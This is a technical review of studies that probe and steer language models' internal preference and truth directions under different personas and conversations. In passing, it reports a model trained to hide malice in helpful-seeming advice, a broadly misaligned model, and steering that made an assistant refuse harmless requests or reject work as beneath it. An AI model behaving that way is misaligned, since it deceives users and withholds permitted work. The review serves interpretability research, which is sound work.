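*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports much lower accuracy for probes that score each reply separately. The probes were usually trained on 500 labelled pairs. Their accuracy was 57% to 62% on HH-RLHF and peaked above 75% on Nectar, another dataset. Shuffling the labels made the average activations for chosen and rejected replies almost the same, so the real labels correspond to some difference in the activations.

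They also report that the two averages were 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart, which makes the difference look far larger than it is. Along a single direction, a gap of 2.6 standard deviations would let a probe sort about 90% of replies correctly. But this gap is measured across thousands of dimensions, where many small differences add up, including some that arise by chance, so accuracy on held-out replies is a better measure.

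Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that their probes are near the ceiling on HH-RLHF, because human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The true ceiling is probably higher. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability $a$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.63$$

which gives $a\approx 0.75$. A probe that always identified the better reply would match a single annotator's label about 75% of the time.

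When asked directly, five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters identified the preferred reply in HH-RLHF 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe had 500 examples of these raters' preferences to learn from, so the models' low accuracy doesn't show that they failed to report information they already had. On Nectar, Qwen 3 14B picked the preferred reply 90% of the time when asked, compared with 75% for the probe on the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

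The result also depends on who gave the ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people with diverse cultural backgrounds, the average activations for chosen and rejected replies differed clearly in a pre-trained Llama model. In the post-trained version, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif think training on one group's preferences makes a model worse at recognising another's.

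### The Ouro correction

Small mistakes in testing can make a weak preference signal look very strong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects the results of its first version. Both versions study Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, and test how well its activations predict the human preference labels in HH-RLHF.

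| | First version | Corrected version | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear evaluator, reads both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always came first |
| Linear probe on the difference | 84.5% | 61.5% | Mirrored examples in training and test data |
| Linear probe on one reply | 21.75% | 54.9% | Replies from one pair in training and test data |

The evaluator is a small neural network that gives a positive score when it predicts that the first of two replies is the preferred one. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When Kirin swapped the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. In 76% of pairs, the evaluator predicted the first reply both before and after the swap.

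If $s(c,r)$ is the score with the chosen reply first and $s(r,c)$ the score with the rejected reply first, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{content}=\tfrac12\,[s(c,r)-s(r,c)], \qquad \text{order}=\tfrac12\,[s(c,r)+s(r,c)]$$

Suppose the scores are 1.0 and 1.6. The order part is 1.3 and the content part is −0.3, so the evaluator leans towards the rejected reply. The original test would have counted this pair as correct because 1.0 is positive. Kirin now scores every pair in both orders and uses only the content part.

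The first version had included a check for this problem, but it couldn't detect a constant bias towards the first reply. Kirin swapped the order of the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, which seemed to show that the evaluator responded to content. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Accuracy actually rose from 64% to 65% during training, but the bias grew and then disappeared, which made accuracy seem to rise from 83% to 95% and then fall to 62%.

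The linear probe's 84.5% came from splitting the data by example instead of by pair. The test set contained $-\Delta x$ for pairs whose $+\Delta x$ was in the training set. This probe has no constant term, so negating an example negates its score, and a probe that had memorised one example also got the negated example right.

Similar leakage pushed the single-reply probe's accuracy far below 50%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. Because the two replies share a conversation, the probe matched the test reply to its partner and predicted the partner's label, which was wrong.

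Kirin's second version fixed the split but introduced an error that lowered the measured accuracy instead of raising it. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, although the two texts in a pair differ only at the end. This made the texts identical in 8% of test pairs, so the probe scored those pairs exactly zero and the test counted them as errors. Accuracy was 56.5%. Giving identical pairs half credit raises it to 60.6%, the same as when Kirin keeps the last 384 tokens and reads the activations from all four passes. The 61.5% in the table comes from the last pass alone.

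The remaining signal is weak but real. Always picking the longer reply gives 51.8% accuracy, and a formula based on the replies' lengths and the size of their activation vectors gives 52.9%.

Sinha and colleagues also use mirrored examples. They describe a five-way split of the data but don't say whether both examples from a pair stay on the same side of it. On UltraFeedback, Galatolo and Beloucif's probe reached only 62%. They used a much smaller model and far fewer labels, which may explain much of the gap, but leakage could explain some of it too.

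### Whether a preference is a comparison

Kirin's first version also claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies, because the probe on differences did so much better than the probe on single replies. The corrected paper withdraws this evidence. Even a real gap would not have supported the claim, because a linear probe on the difference calculates

$$w^\top(x_{\text{chosen}}-x_{\text{rejected}})=w^\top x_{\text{chosen}}-w^\top x_{\text{rejected}}$$

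The right-hand side scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C, so the probe can't represent a preference that exists only in the comparison, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The two linear probes differ only in how Kirin trained them. On the same pairs, the probe trained on differences got 61.5% right and the one trained on single replies got 60.8%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

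Kirin tested the claim with two nonlinear networks, one that scores each reply separately and one that takes both replies as input. They reached 64.9% and 65.6%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points. Under a rule Kirin had set in advance, this left the question unresolved. In two secondary comparisons, one using all four passes and one using another version of Ouro, taking both replies as input gave no advantage of more than a point.

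Gilg and colleagues' probe can't represent comparative preferences either, since it also gives each task a single score. But circular choices were rare in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, which suggests that how much a model likes an option doesn't depend heavily on the alternative, at least when the options are descriptions of states of the world.

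## What happens to the readout when the persona or prompt changes

A probe that predicts a model's preferences on unseen topics may still rely on a very good description of each task rather than a representation of preference. To test for this, researchers keep the task fixed, change the model's attitude to it, and check whether the readout changes too. A feature that represents only the subject of a cheese recipe should stay the same whether the model loves or hates cheese.

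Researchers usually change a model's attitude by adding text before the task. This text can also change descriptive features of the whole prompt, such as whether the task is about something mentioned earlier. The strength of a fixed-item test depends on which of these features it rules out.

### Changing the attitude but not the task

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project as Gilg and colleagues' paper, describes the simplest test. The test covers eight subjects that the probe was not trained on, including cheese, cats and gardening. Each subject has one prompt that expresses love for it, one that expresses dislike, and six new tasks. For each task, the researchers measured how much a prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing the task and how much it changed the readout. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks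 and at 0.95 across tasks whose subject matched the prompt.

The 0.95 may mostly reflect the difference between love and hate. Suppose the positive prompts raise the probability of choosing a task by 0.4 on average and the negative ones lower it by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Suppose also that the readout rises or falls by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if the two changes are unrelated within each group, their correlation over all the targeted tasks is

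$$\frac{0.4\times 1}{\sqrt{(0.4^2+0.1^2)(1^2+0.25^2)}}\approx 0.94$$

A correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that the readout moves in the right direction, but not that it moves further for tasks whose appeal changes more. A harder test in the same report measured a full set of utilities under each prompt. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with these new utilities. A probe that kept reproducing the default preferences would have scored about 0.11, which is the correlation between the default utilities and the new ones.

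A feature that detects mentions of cheese can't explain these results, because it would respond the same way to love and hate. A feature for the prompt's general tone might, since one prompt is cheerful and the other isn't. Gilg and colleagues also used prompts that pair a like with a dislike, such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and the reverse, and tested them on tasks that combine the two subjects, such as a maths problem about cheese. Both prompts mention the same subjects and contain one like and one dislike, so neither mention nor overall tone distinguishes them. Across 48 such prompts, changes in the readout still correlated at 0.88 with changes in choice on targeted tasks.

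The most fine-grained test changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. The character is fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and finds them painfully dull in another. Gilg and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 tasks, one of which matched the changed sentence. On Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first in 36 of 40 comparisons; random ranking would do so about once. According to the earlier report, the matching task came second in the other four, behind a similar task. On Qwen, it came first in 26 of 28.

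A descriptive probe could respond to the single edit, because the edit changes whether the earlier text expresses enthusiasm for the task's subject, and that is also a description of the text. Gilg and colleagues' argument that such a probe should not respond is therefore too strong. A text encoder that reads the biography along with the task might represent this enthusiasm, but the encoder results in the paper come from other tests. Attributing the enthusiasm to someone else, as in "your sister adores cheese", could help isolate the model's own attitude. A feature for enthusiasm about cheese should still rise, while the model's preference should change much less.

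### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

The same logic applies when a prompt describes a character instead of stating a taste. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, written by a language model. For each request, they inserted a reply that fulfilled it, as if the model had written the reply, and read the probe at the end of that reply. They did this with no persona prompt and again with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They also fitted a probe to a text encoder's output for the same conversations. The figures show the average readout for harmful conversations minus the average for harmless ones:

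| | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The signs of these figures are meaningful even though the zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary, because each figure is the difference between two readouts, so any constant cancels. Under the evil persona, Gemma's readout was higher for the harmful conversations, while the encoder's was still higher for the harmless ones.

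The encoder's gap shrank by about two thirds, possibly because adding the same long description to both conversations makes their encodings more alike, whatever the description contains. A control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, was used to test whether any persona prompt would reverse the sign. The gap shrank under Aura but kept its sign.

A sign flip alone is weak evidence that a readout reflects an evaluation. When the researchers told the model to lie, the encoder's readout flipped on true and false statements, so text can produce a flip without any model making choices. The evidence from the evil persona is that the model's readout and the encoder's differ on the same conversations.

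That contrast is also narrow, because the clean flip occurred only on Gemma and only at the end of the inserted reply. On Qwen at the same position, and on both models at the end of the user's request, the gap moved towards zero without crossing it. At the end of the request, the encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference probe did. Qwen's readout did flip on political statements when the prompt described a Democrat or a Republican. On Gemma, the same prompts only weakened the separation, and by unequal amounts.

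The readout position, at the end of the inserted reply, might also explain the flip. By then, the model appears to have already done the task. A harmful answer is out of character for the Assistant, and a helpful one is out of character for Damien Kross, so the readout could reflect how well the answer fits the character rather than how much the character likes the task. Reading the probe after in-character and out-of-character answers to the same harmless task would help separate these explanations.

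### Transfer between personas

A probe trained on one persona's choices may also predict another's. Gilg and colleagues tried 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the prompts by the preferences they produced, and chose six personas from different groups: Aura, the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. With the Assistant, there are seven personas and 42 ordered pairs of a training persona and a target persona. For each pair, the researchers applied the training persona's probe to activations produced under the target persona's prompt, then compared the readouts with the target's utilities.

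The baseline is again the correlation between the two personas' utilities, which is what a probe would achieve if it only reproduced the training persona's preferences. For the evil persona, this baseline was −0.146, while the probe's correlation was +0.243. If the values are jointly normal, the probe put about 58% of task pairs in the evil persona's order, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance, while the Assistant's utilities put about 45% in that order.

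The probe beat the baseline for all 42 ordered pairs, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Transfer was often much better in one direction than the other. The contrarian's probe was the least accurate on its own persona but transferred best, while the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst.

The result for the evil persona seems to depend on details of the method. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also tested a persona called Damien Kross, using more training tasks and reading a different token. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with this persona's utilities, which means it ranked the persona's tasks slightly backwards, although −0.16 could still beat a more negative baseline. A probe trained on another villain reached 0.68.

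### Whether beating the baseline proves a shared representation

A probe can beat the utility correlation without any shared evaluative representation. Suppose tasks vary in two unrelated ways, how interesting they are ($e$) and how harmful they are ($h$), with equal variance. Both personas like interesting tasks, but they disagree about harm:

$$u_{\text{Assistant}}=3e-4h, \qquad u_{\text{evil}}=3e+4h$$

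The correlation between these utilities is $(9-16)/25=-0.28$. Now suppose the evil prompt weakens the signal for harm, so that the Assistant's probe gives $3e-h$. Its correlation with the evil persona's utilities is

$$\frac{9-4}{5\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32$$

The probe easily beats the baseline, but its readout still falls for harmful tasks and doesn't reflect this persona's liking for them. The probe could be detecting two descriptive features, one of which has become weaker.

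This is a realistic possibility. Gilg and colleagues measured transfer at the end of the user's turn, where the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse under the evil persona. A better comparison would be to train a text-encoder probe on the Assistant's utilities and apply it to each task together with the evil prompt. The paper's encoder comparison covers the harmful and harmless conversations but not the 42 transfers.

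Noise in the baseline is less of a concern. A probe can average out errors in the training persona's measured utilities, and so correlate better with a second persona's utilities than the measured ones do. But these errors would lower the baseline by only about 3%, since utilities from repeated runs in the earlier report had a correlation of 0.94.

The transferred predictions also strongly reflect the training persona's preferences. Across the 30 ordered pairs that exclude the Assistant, their correlation averaged 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with the target's. If a probe trained on the mathematician were applied to the slacker, its predictions would therefore typically match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the slacker's.

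This bias isn't specifically towards the Assistant. On one view of language models, a single underlying agent plays every persona, so the probes might all be partly detecting that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues controlled for the utilities of the training and target personas, then measured how much the predictions still resembled the utilities of each other persona. The predictions most resembled the mathematician's utilities, followed by the Assistant's, which were about level with Aura's and the strategist's. They conclude that the probes don't lean towards any clear set of preferences common to all personas.

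The average cosine similarity between the seven probes' directions was 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still have closely correlated readouts, and Gilg and colleagues make a similar point in their defence. But the low similarity is probably not just estimation noise, since the Assistant's direction changed much less when the researchers refitted it without all the tasks from one source. Correlating the readouts of two persona probes on the same activations would show how much the probes overlap in practice.

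Differences between the prompts could account for part of the low cosine, because much smaller changes than a long character description can also shift a direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), two directions for whether a model is being evaluated were much less aligned when built from different wordings of the concept than when built from the same wording on separate halves of the data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, asking whether a statement is correct had a similar effect on truth directions.

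The best evidence that personas share a preference representation comes from training on several of them. With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Leaving out the target persona makes this a stricter test, as it did for truth probes. However, four personas are more likely than one to include a character whose tastes resemble the target's, so a fairer baseline would be the best prediction of the target's utilities from those of all four training personas.

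### Characters trained into the weights

The personas so far come from prompts, but developers can also train a character into a model's weights. Gilg and colleagues tested a probe on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or loving. For all 11, the predictions of a probe trained on the ordinary version had a higher correlation with the character's utilities than the ordinary version's own utilities did. One character had learned to hide malice in advice that seemed helpful. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary version's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These figures use the best of five layers for each character, which slightly favours the probe.

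In a second experiment, probes barely transferred between the ordinary model and a sadistic version of it. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to act as a sadist, and the resulting model chose the harmful task 78% of the time. Probes worked on the version they were trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for the ordinary model and 0.71 for the sadist. The correlation was −0.10 when the ordinary model's probe was applied to the sadist, and +0.05 when the sadist's probe was applied to the ordinary model.

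This is evidence against a representation that all characters share, but its strength is hard to judge. By the standard used for prompted personas, the baseline for −0.10 is the correlation between the two sets of utilities. The sadist's preferences among topics were roughly the reverse of the ordinary model's, so that correlation could well be below −0.10, in which case even this result would beat the baseline. The experiment also combines a larger model, a different architecture and a change to the weights, any of which could have reduced transfer. Training Gemma to be a sadist would separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of changing the model, because transfer to prompted personas already works on Gemma.

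Gilg and colleagues weakened their claims over time. In an abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, they described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In a later version, they claim only that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The narrower wording fits the results much better. The probes beat the baseline 42 times, which shows that they do more than repeat the training persona's preferences, but most of what they predict still resembles those preferences.

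### Preference or compliance with the prompt

Even the results that hold up could be explained more simply if the direction tracks compliance with the persona prompt. The evil prompt describes someone who wants to write threatening messages, so a request for one fits the instructions. The direction would then give this request a high readout whether or not the model had anything like a preference for it.

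Gilg and colleagues accept that they can't exclude every explanation of this kind, but they give several replies, some based on steering. They also point out that they trained the probe without a persona prompt, so the training never rewarded it for detecting compliance with one. They acknowledge that this is an argument and not a result. Even without a persona prompt, the Assistant tends to refuse harmful requests and choose tasks it is willing to do, so a general feature for "I will go along with this" could predict its utilities quite well.

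The prompts with conflicting likes provide a better reply. "You love math; you find cheese tedious" doesn't settle whether to choose a maths problem about cheese, yet the readout followed the model's choices. The readout could still be measuring how well a task fits the prompt as a whole, and the model could be choosing on the same basis. It is unclear how different that is from a preference when the prompt is the only source of the character's tastes. The characters trained into Llama's weights avoid this problem because the model received no persona prompt, though it was still instructed to choose a task.

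One commenter on the earlier report made a related objection, that the probe might detect which task the text is likely to focus on next, which would predict choices without any evaluation. The reply was that the probe reads prompts with only one task, which rules out a signal that compares two options. This doesn't rule out a signal for how fully the model is about to engage with that task.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the compliance explanation more directly on truth probes. They asked for answers in square brackets, then gave the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", these were "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should read higher on "(13)", while one that tracks compliance should read higher on "[11]". They also built test sets in which false answers were more likely than true ones, and others in which the current character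 privately believed something false. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe trained on simple facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three.

Preference researchers could borrow this design with a prompt describing a character who hates cheese but whose job requires choosing tasks about cheese. For those tasks, a preference readout should fall and a compliance readout should rise. They would also have to ask the character which tasks it would choose on a day off, because its choices at work would no longer show what it likes.

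### Truth directions over a conversation

The fixed-item design works for truth as well. Researchers can keep a question and its answers fixed, change the conversation before them, and see whether the readout changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this with yes-or-no questions, mainly on Gemma-3-27B. They read the activation at the answer word, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and trained a logistic probe to identify the factual answer. Their margin adds up the difference over all questions:

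$$\text{margin}=\sum_q \big[\phi(q,a_q^{+})-\phi(q,a_q^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's output before conversion to a probability, $a_q^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q$, and $a_q^{-}$ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −0.5 and 1.5, the question adds −2, and the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

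In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for basic science questions. The first probe may therefore have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the facts. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labelled by the facts, so that a new probe had to work both with and without the reversal.

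The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed these conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's part. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

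| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The readout barely changed on general facts, so a check on well-known facts would have missed the problem. Researchers could have corrected a complete reversal by changing the sign, but not this failure, because the same direction worked for one question and failed for another at the same point in the conversation.

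The changes seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin went back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, although the story was full of false claims. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly reversed the change in the margin. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes.

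These results come from only a few conversations. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, which may be worse at using a long context. Only the opposite-day result could be reproduced on Qwen3-14B, because that model answered the questions about consciousness no better than chance even without a conversation. The labels for those questions are also debatable, since they count a denial of conscious experience as factual. The chakras conversation avoids most of this uncertainty and gave the same result.

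If a preference readout is an evaluative representation, it should change when a persona prompt changes what the model chooses. But if a conversation changes what the model asserts and the truth readout changes too, the readout has stopped tracking the facts, which are still the same. It might still track what the current character treats as true, but it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion for a belief of the model.

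Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller changes in truth readouts in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. The researchers compared false claims that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the readout so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

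With a persona prompt, the model gave the character's identity in every test answer, but its truth readout changed little. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the readout for the character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, and a more intensive method of character training raised it by 0.124. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the readout for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28. When challenged, the model trained on 300 answers defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, while the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time.

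The activations did contain information about what each character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the old beliefs from other false claims, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The plain cosine can mislead, but this result is at least compatible with the model representing a character's opinions without representing them as true.

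It is unclear why Lampinen and colleagues found a much larger effect than Sturgeon and colleagues. They read an answer that the model had apparently given, while Sturgeon and colleagues read a statement in the user's message. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The conversations in which the truth readout reversed also contained several turns in which the model endorsed the false view, whereas a persona prompt only describes a character. To test whether these earlier endorsements explain the larger effect, researchers could replay a long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether and apply both kinds of probe to the same model.

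## Steering, removing and transplanting representations

Even when a probe tracks a model's preferences from one persona to another, it shows only that the activations contain information about those preferences. For the same reason, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models more accurate without retraining them, treats a representation that predicts truth labels only as a possible place to intervene.

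Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour, and ablation tests whether behaviour depends on it. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to locate the information that determines the output. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, steering with a direction can induce a behaviour that still occurs when the direction is ablated.

The outcome that researchers measure matters as much as the intervention. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. Steering changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, which is a change in behaviour. When they erased the signal, a probe could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and they concluded that the signal was necessary. But the erasure method is designed to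 make linear probes fail, so this result shows that the probe needed the signal without establishing whether the model needs it.

### Steering one task up and the other down

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B while it chose between two tasks. At one layer, they added the preference direction to the activations at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other:

$$x'_{\text{one}} = x_{\text{one}} + c\,n\,u, \qquad x'_{\text{other}} = x_{\text{other}} - c\,n\,u$$

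Here $u$ is the preference direction scaled to length one, $n$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $c$ sets the steering strength. The experiment used 150 pairs of tasks in both orders and steered towards each task in turn, so that a tendency to choose the first task would cancel out.

Among replies in which the model made a choice, it chose the task with the added direction about 1% of the time when steered at layer 23 with $c=-0.06$, and about 99% of the time with $c=+0.06$. Steering with a random direction of the same size had no effect.

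The procedure has two flaws, which Gilg and colleagues report themselves. They chose layer 23 using a separate set of 50 pairs, but two of those pairs reappear among the 150, and 38 of the 150 contain at least one task from the earlier set. They also settled on the range from −0.06 to 0.06 after they had seen the results, partly because larger pushes made the text less coherent. Neither flaw can explain an effect of this size. Even if the model had chosen the steered task every time in the 38 overlapping pairs, it would still have to choose it in

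$$\frac{0.99\times150-38}{112}\approx 98.7\%$$

of cases in the other 112 to reach 99% overall. The choice of range affects how extreme the two end points look, so the exact figures deserve less trust than the existence of a large effect.

The random-direction control rules out only the possibility that any push this large would have the same effect. The preference direction might still make a task more prominent in the model's processing without making it more attractive. Adding a prominence direction to one task and subtracting it from the other could produce the same curve. A more informative control would use a direction for prominence or for a descriptive feature such as easiness.

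Steering only one task produced a total swing, from one end of the range to the other, that was about half as large. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the direction from one task could make the model reject it every time, but adding the direction made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the Assistant already values most harmless tasks highly, so there is little room to raise them further. This asymmetry is a hint against the prominence explanation, since a prominence direction would have no obvious reason to show it.

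### Why the first attempt found less

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the project's earlier report, described its causal evidence as weak. It used the same design on 300 pairs for which the model had no firm preference, choosing each task between 20% and 80% of the time. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points at best, while a random direction changed it by −0.8 points on average. This contrasts sharply with the later result, since borderline pairs should be the easiest to move.

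The later experiment used a push twice as large, 6% of the typical activation length instead of 3%, but this probably explains only part of the difference. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Steering Works* that small pushes change the log-odds of a target behaviour, $\log[p/(1-p)]$ for a probability $p$, roughly in proportion to their size. A 17-point rise from 50% to 67% raises the log-odds from 0 to about 0.7. Doubling the push would raise them to about 1.4, which is a probability of about 80%, well short of 99%.

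The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. The earlier direction came from layer 31, where it predicted utilities best. When Gilg and colleagues later tried 20 layers, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and stopped working above layer 35. Preferences can be read well at layer 31, but by then the model may have finished comparing the two tasks, so changing the activations at their tokens would be too late to affect the comparison.

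The earlier report's experiment on ratings fits this account, since the later position seems to have been the one that mattered there too. When the model rated a single task, steering at the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect, but steering at the token that starts the model's turn raised the ratings in two of three response formats.

### Steering other personas

Gilg and colleagues then steered six personas with the direction they had fitted to the Assistant's choices. The difference between the two ends of the range averaged about 90 percentage points and was at least 81 for every persona. They also tested whether the persona prompt had to come directly before the tasks, by moving the evil persona's prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation:

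| Persona and steering | Chose the steered task at $c=-0.06$ | At $c=+0.06$ |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, both tasks | 1% | 99% |
| Average of six personas, both tasks | 5% | 95% |
| Evil persona, both tasks | 6% | 94% |
| Evil persona, both tasks, prompt in an earlier turn | 10% | 90% |
| Evil persona, one task | 26% | 72% |
| Evil persona, one task, prompt in an earlier turn | 31% | 68% |

This steering result is stronger evidence than probe transfer that the personas share a representation. A probe can transfer because two personas like some of the same things, but steering works only if the later layers respond to the direction in the same way under both prompts. However, the personas could share only a response to prominence, which would carry over to any character.

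Steering could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction therefore doesn't track compliance with the persona prompt, since a compliance direction would have pushed this persona towards the harmful task whichever task they steered. That would be true if the direction represented a general urge to comply. But it could also represent how well each task fits the model's instructions, in which case adding it to a helpful task would make the model treat that task as the fitting one.

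The one-task results for pairs of harmless tasks favour the evaluative reading. Adding the direction to one task in the pair barely raised the chance of choosing that task under the Assistant, but raised it above 70% under the evil persona. This difference is expected if the Assistant already rates harmless tasks near the top of its scale and the evil persona doesn't.

The direction also affects open-ended answers. When steered one way along it, the Assistant refused harmless requests and rated its willingness to do a task at 0 out of 10. When steered the other way, it gave a rating of 12 out of 10 but turned down some work as beneath it. Refusals at both ends are hard to explain if the direction represents compliance. These are a few selected examples, though, and the earlier report found no strong effect on open-ended answers in a small sample. Steering also changed some of the model's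 safety-related behaviour.

### Good predictions without control

The probe predicts preferences better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changes Qwen's choices. At the layers Gilg and colleagues compared, the probe's correlation with held-out utilities was 0.946 for Qwen and 0.874 for Gemma, while steering swung choices by 0.06 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma. Increasing the steering strength on Qwen up to 40 times gave swings of between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady rise.

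Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mixture-of-experts architecture may be responsible. In this architecture, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. Other researchers have found that steering with a single direction works less well in such models, and that methods that account for this routing can restore control.

The experiment was also a small pilot, with ten pairs of tasks and six layers. Ten pairs are enough to rule out an effect like Gemma's at the layers tested, but the choice of layers is a bigger problem. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, steering worked from about 27% to 42% of the way through the model. The Qwen pilot tested layers at 25% and 50% but none in between. It tried the larger pushes only at 79%, where steering no longer worked on Gemma. Qwen may well have a layer where the direction controls choices, and the pilot could easily have missed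 it.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar gap for a different kind of choice. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated prompts about settled outcomes from prompts about open ones, including new prompts written by another model. They then steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

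When Walsh and Barkett steered towards "settled" or "open", the median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs in both cases, whereas a direction that controlled the wager should raise it one way and lower it the other. Without steering, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the readout, but this difference fell to 5 francs once they controlled for features of the prompt such as its subject and the amount of money involved.

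The paper concludes that successfully reading out a representation is not enough to show that a model relies on it. The conclusion is right, but the experiment is a fairly weak test of it. When asked directly whether an outcome was settled or open, the model was correct only 52% of the time, and steering changed its answers only slightly. A model that can't report the distinction when asked may have no process that uses it, so the direction may have had nothing to control.

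### Steering truth directions

Truth directions often control what a model says about a statement, as with the probes of Mendozza and Søgaard described earlier. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, pushing activations along a difference-in-means direction switched models' answers between "true" and "false" in almost every case, except for Qwen on some datasets. Mistral and Qwen needed larger pushes than LLaMA. These are the best results across the layers and steering strengths tested.

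Switching a label is limited evidence of belief, because the steering direction may only affect the word the model is about to write. A belief should also affect how the model judges other claims. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama2-13b. They gave the model premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", followed by a hypothesis, such as the claim that New York's shortest day falls in December. They then moved the premises' activations towards "false" and measured the hypothesis's readout along the same direction.

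The readout fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premises supported, and rose for hypotheses that they contradicted. If attention had simply copied the added vector to later tokens, the readout would have fallen in both cases. The model seems to use the premise's position along the direction when it evaluates the hypothesis, much as someone who stops believing a premise should doubt what follows from it. However, the experiment measured the effect with a readout, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would change too.

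A direction that works for every kind of truth may be poor for steering. Ying and colleagues found that steering along domain-specific directions raised a model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along their most general direction slightly lowered it. They suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce true answers, though the general direction may also just be a sum of unrelated signals, as discussed earlier.

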